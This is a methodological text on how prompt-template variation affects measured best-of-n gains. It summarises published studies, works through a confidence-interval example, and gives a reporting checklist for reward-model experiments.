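Sclar and colleagues found little regularity in how small format changes combine. They took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so in 32.4 percent of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent for other tasks, close to the 33.3 percent expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Knowing that one change helped is therefore little use in predicting whether the next will. Their evidence comes from classification tasks and 2023 models, so format changes may combine more predictably in newer models.

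A crossed design runs every combination and reveals these dependencies, but the number of runs multiplies with each new setting. A randomly sampled design runs only some of the combinations, say 20 of the 120. It gives a fair estimate of the average gain and its variation, but too few runs share any one pair of settings to measure how the two interact.

For best-of-n, the compute requirements suggest drawing the generation templates at random and scoring each resulting pool with every scoring template. Four generation templates and five scoring templates give 20 gains but only four independent pools, so treating the gains as independent would make the interval much too narrow. It is safer to average the five gains within each generation template, then compute the interval from the four averages.

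### How much variation to expect between formats

Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks and found a median spread of 7.5 points between the best and worst accuracy. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Part of the spread came from how answers were parsed. When an answer counted only if its opening words matched the key, 24 percent of single small format changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11 percent when the score depended on which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability.

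Format also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, their order reversed by at least 2 points under another format 14 percent of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significant difference under one format can therefore still come from choosing a format that happens to suit one model.

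Scores can vary much less between templates when they are averaged over a broad benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 prompt templates. Within a subject, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Across all subjects, the gaps were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template.

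The *p1* study gives a way to separate real differences between templates from sampling noise. Let aₙ be the true accuracy with system prompt n, ā the average of these accuracies, and vₙ the variance that random sampling of answers adds to the measurement. For N system prompts,

expected observed variance = ((N − 1)/N²) Σ vₙ + (1/N) Σ (aₙ − ā)².

The first term is noise, which is inversely proportional to the total number of answers per system prompt. The second is the real variance between system prompts. Gao and colleagues estimated both for 16 system prompts, with 128 answers to each question. The real variance was larger than the noise on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but smaller on AIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. A sweep on such problems therefore needs many more answers to distinguish a real difference between templates from noise.

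Adding questions reduces the noise but can also reduce the real variance between prompts. On AIME, different system prompts did better on different questions, so these differences cancelled out as the set grew. A sweep on 20 questions may therefore exaggerate how much format affects the average on 500. Gao and colleagues propose keeping the questions on which system prompts differ most. This helps in a search for better prompts, but in a sweep it would inflate the variation between formats. Their rewards also score only correctness, so the split between noise and real variance could differ for the gain from a reward model.

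When preferences cancel in the average, they still affect individual prompts. Suppose one template answers the first of two questions correctly and another answers only the second. Both score 50 percent, yet the result for each question depends entirely on the template. Sadrieh measures this with

1 − (gap between the best and worst template's average)/(average gap on a single example).

It equals 1 for the two templates above, and 0 if one template is best on every example and another is worst on every example. Across four models and eleven datasets, it averaged 54 percent. It exceeded 70 percent on two kinds of language-understanding task but was only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where a few templates did poorly throughout. The datasets had between 5 and 15 templates, and having more templates tends to widen the gap on single examples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They are still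 another reason to report the flip rate alongside the gain.

A format that works well for one model may not suit another. Sadrieh looked for the best single template for training each of two small models, and the choices matched on only about 30 percent of datasets. Maia Polo and colleagues also found no consistent preferences across models. A team that tunes a template on one policy shouldn't assume it is a fair default for the next.

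### Estimating many formats from a few runs

Testing 100 templates on every prompt is rarely affordable, but the results for different templates and prompts overlap enough that most of the table can stay empty. Maia Polo and colleagues fill it in with a method called PromptEval. It gives each template i a strength θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

P(correct answer) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ).

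A template of strength 1 has a 73 percent chance of a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. Accounting for difficulty prevents a template from looking good merely because it received easy questions. A template's score combines its observed results with the model's predictions for the questions it never received. If it ran on 25 of 500 questions, its observed accuracy has a weight of 5 percent and the average prediction 95 percent. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that the results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

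PromptEval samples so that every template and every question gets roughly equal coverage. At each step, it picks a template among those with the fewest runs so far, then picks the question with the fewest runs among those the template hasn't yet had, choosing any one of them if several tie. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to evaluate two templates in full. Estimating the median took few runs, but estimating the best and worst few percent took more.

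The balanced sampling applies directly to best-of-n, where one run means generating and scoring a whole pool for one prompt. The statistical model needs some adaptation because a gain is a difference and can be negative. One option is to fit it separately to the selected answers and to random draws, then subtract the second result from the first. The model also assumes that a template helps or hurts all questions alike, which conflicts with Sadrieh's findings. Balanced sampling should limit the resulting error in the estimated averages, but the fitted model can't show which prompts a template harms. Maia Polo and colleagues did not test the method on gains from selection.

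FormatSpread is instead designed to find the best and worst formats quickly. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a distribution of plausible accuracies for each format given the results so far. It draws one value from each distribution, runs the next batch of questions on the format with the highest draw, and updates. FormatSpread uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, it came within 1 point of the true spread between the best and worst formats, while dividing the evaluations equally among formats came within 4 points.

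Thompson sampling suits a search for the worst-format gain, but it estimates the average gain poorly because it runs few evaluations on formats that look ordinary. To report both figures, researchers can use balanced sampling first and then search among the weakest formats.

### Averaging rewards over templates

An experimenter can also have the reward model score each candidate with several templates, then select the candidate with the highest average score. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do something similar when they label training data. They rate each step of a mathematics solution by how much it raises a language model's probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones, and average this over four prompts with slightly different wording. A process reward model trained on these labels selected better solutions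 than one trained on labels from repeated sampling. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, for example, it reached 76.3 percent against 73.5. That comparison covers the whole labelling method, so it doesn't show how much averaging over four prompts contributed.

The linear model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of averaging scores across templates. Suppose each template adds independent noise to the scores, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of quality within a prompt. The pick then has 1/√1.09, or 96 percent, of the quality of a perfect pick. Averaging four templates halves the noise to 0.15 and raises this to 99 percent. That is a small improvement for four times the scoring, and averaging would not remove a markdown bonus that appears with every template. If one template spreads the scores more widely than the others, it will dominate the average unless the experimenter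 rescales the scores first.

Averaging scores across templates is a different selection method from scoring with one template, so its gain doesn't estimate what a user with one template would get. A report should present this gain separately from the average of the gains under single templates.

In Sadrieh's results, training on more templates improved accuracy and consistency, but on familiar tasks each new template helped less than the one before. On unfamiliar tasks, one of the two models did better with two templates than with three, probably because the third was poor. The number of templates needed to measure a gain, rather than to train a model, depends on how much the gain varies between formats, which the experimenter can calculate.

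### A worked interval

Suppose five generation templates that differ only in nuisance changes give gains of 6.1, 4.8, 7.0, 1.2 and 5.4 points. Their average is 4.9 and their standard deviation 2.22. The standard error of the average is 2.22/√5, or 0.995. With five values, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 2.776, so the 95 percent interval is

4.9 ± 2.776 × 0.995, or about 2.1 to 7.7.

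Resampling the prompts under a single format might give a margin of only ±1.5. A team that used the first template would report a gain of 6.1 (interval 4.6 to 7.6), while a team that used the fourth would report 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7). The two intervals don't overlap, even though both teams tested the same method on the same prompts.

Sampling noise explains little of this variation. A margin of ±1.5 corresponds to a variance of about 0.59, while the observed variance between the five gains is 4.95. Noise therefore accounts for at most 12 percent of the observed variance, and the real standard deviation between formats is about 2.1 points.

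A team that reported only its best format would give a gain of 7.0 ± 1.5, an interval that excludes the average gain of 4.9. This overstatement grows with the number of formats tried. The table assumes that gains are normally distributed with an average of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 2.22.

| Formats tried | Expected best gain | Expected worst gain | Margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
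| 5 | 7.5 | 2.3 | ±2.8 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.5 | ±1.6 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 0.7 | ±1.0 |

Trying more formats makes the average gain more precise, but the best gain becomes more misleading. The best and worst gains both depend on how many formats the team tried, so they mean little without that number. In the FormatSpread study, doubling the number of formats from 10 to 20 would widen the spread between the best and worst formats by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks.

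The best format may not stay the best. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially when the budget is small. It recommends choosing by the lower end of each prompt's confidence interval. A template with a gain of 7.0 ± 3.0 would then lose to one with 6.1 ± 1.5, because their lower ends are 4.0 and 4.6. Even with this rule, the team should measure the chosen template's gain on new prompts.

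The main assumption behind the interval of 2.1 to 7.7 is that the five templates are random draws from a larger set of formats, and that the claim concerns the average over that set. A grammar like FormatSpread's defines such a set. If a researcher instead wrote the five templates by hand, there is no defined set, and the templates probably resemble each other more than the ones other people would write. In that case the interval is too narrow for a general claim.

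The calculation also assumes that the gains are roughly normally distributed, which five values are too few to confirm. The fourth gain has a large influence, and without it the average would be 5.8 and the interval 4.3 to 7.3. If that template turned out to contain a word limit, the team would be right to exclude it, but they should have noticed the limit before seeing the result.

Furthermore, the interval describes the average gain over formats. Someone about to use one new template from the same set needs a prediction interval, which is

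4.9 ± 2.776 × 2.22 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −1.9 to 11.7.

The data are therefore good evidence that selection helps on average, but they don't rule out a loss with the next template.

Finally, all five gains come from the same prompts. Accounting for the choice of prompts could raise the standard error from 1.0 to as much as 1.3. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski handled a similar problem by resampling prompts and training seeds together, and the same method works for prompts and formats. With only five formats, though, a simple bootstrap makes the margin too narrow, since resampling the five gains would give roughly ±1.7 instead of ±2.8. If the claim is about the best format, the best has to be chosen again in every resample.

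Comparing two reward models on the same formats can be much more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose a second reward model has gains of 5.0, 4.1, 5.9, 0.5 and 4.5 with the same five templates. Its average is 4.0, and its interval overlaps heavily with the first model's. But the first model leads by 1.1, 0.7, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.9 points, an average of 0.9 with an interval of about 0.65 to 1.15. Pairing helps this much only if formats affect both models alike. The weak agreement between language models in the studies above suggests that real leads will often vary more than in this example.

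### What to report

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software-engineering systems built on language models, recommends reporting average quality, its stability across runs and the uncertainty of both. It also suggests sampling until the estimate reaches a precision chosen in advance or the budget runs out. With a standard deviation of 2.22 points between formats, estimating the average gain to within ±1.5 points would take eleven formats. The stopping rule should depend on the width of the confidence interval, because a team that stops as soon as the gain looks significant will tend to overstate it.

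A report on a best-of-n experiment should contain:

1. The exact text of every template and judge prompt, how the team chose them, and how many it tried, including any it dropped.
2. The number of prompts and candidates, the tie rule, and the versions of the policies and reward models.
3. The gain under each nuisance format, the average with its interval over formats, and the worst gain. Formats that change the task need separate results.
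4. The scores of the random draw, the random-parseable baseline and the selected answer under each generation template.
5. The selection flip rate for each change to the scoring, next to the noise floor.
6. The difference between the pool and the selected answers in length, markdown and features that the team did not try to control.
7. The judge's agreement with itself when the prompt is identical.

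Readers need the fourth item because a weak template can inflate the gain. Going from 50 to 58 percent accuracy is a larger gain than going from 60 to 66 percent, but the selected answers are less accurate.

Lamparth recommends testing methods that correct a reward model's bias on at least two policies, under best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, expressed confidence and flattery. The paper's survey of 30 published correction methods found none that reported enough to show that the bias had gone rather than moved to another feature.

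### Reading another group's claim

| Look for | Possible problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Number of formats tried | The gain is the best of many |
| Flip rate and noise floor | Many picks changed in ways that cancelled out |
| Worst-format gain | The method fails with some ordinary templates |
| Length and markdown of the selected answers and of the pool | The reward model selected for length or styling |
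| Baselines with the same template | The gain came from a better prompt or from parsing |
| Several reward models and policies | The result holds for one pair only |
| Repeated judge calls | Differences between judge prompts are random variation |

Suppose a group reports a gain of 7.0 ± 1.5 points from best-of-64, using one policy, one reward model and one template. If gains on similar tasks vary between formats as they did in the worked example, a reader can add that variance to the sampling variance:

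√(0.59 + 4.36) ≈ 2.2, for a margin of 1.96 × 2.2, or about ±4.4.

The group's gain of 7.0 gives an estimated range of 2.6 to 11.4 for the average gain over formats, assuming the group chose its template before seeing any results. If it tried ten templates and kept the best, the true average could easily be below 4.9, because with an average of 4.9 the best of ten would be expected to gain 8.3, which is more than 7.0.
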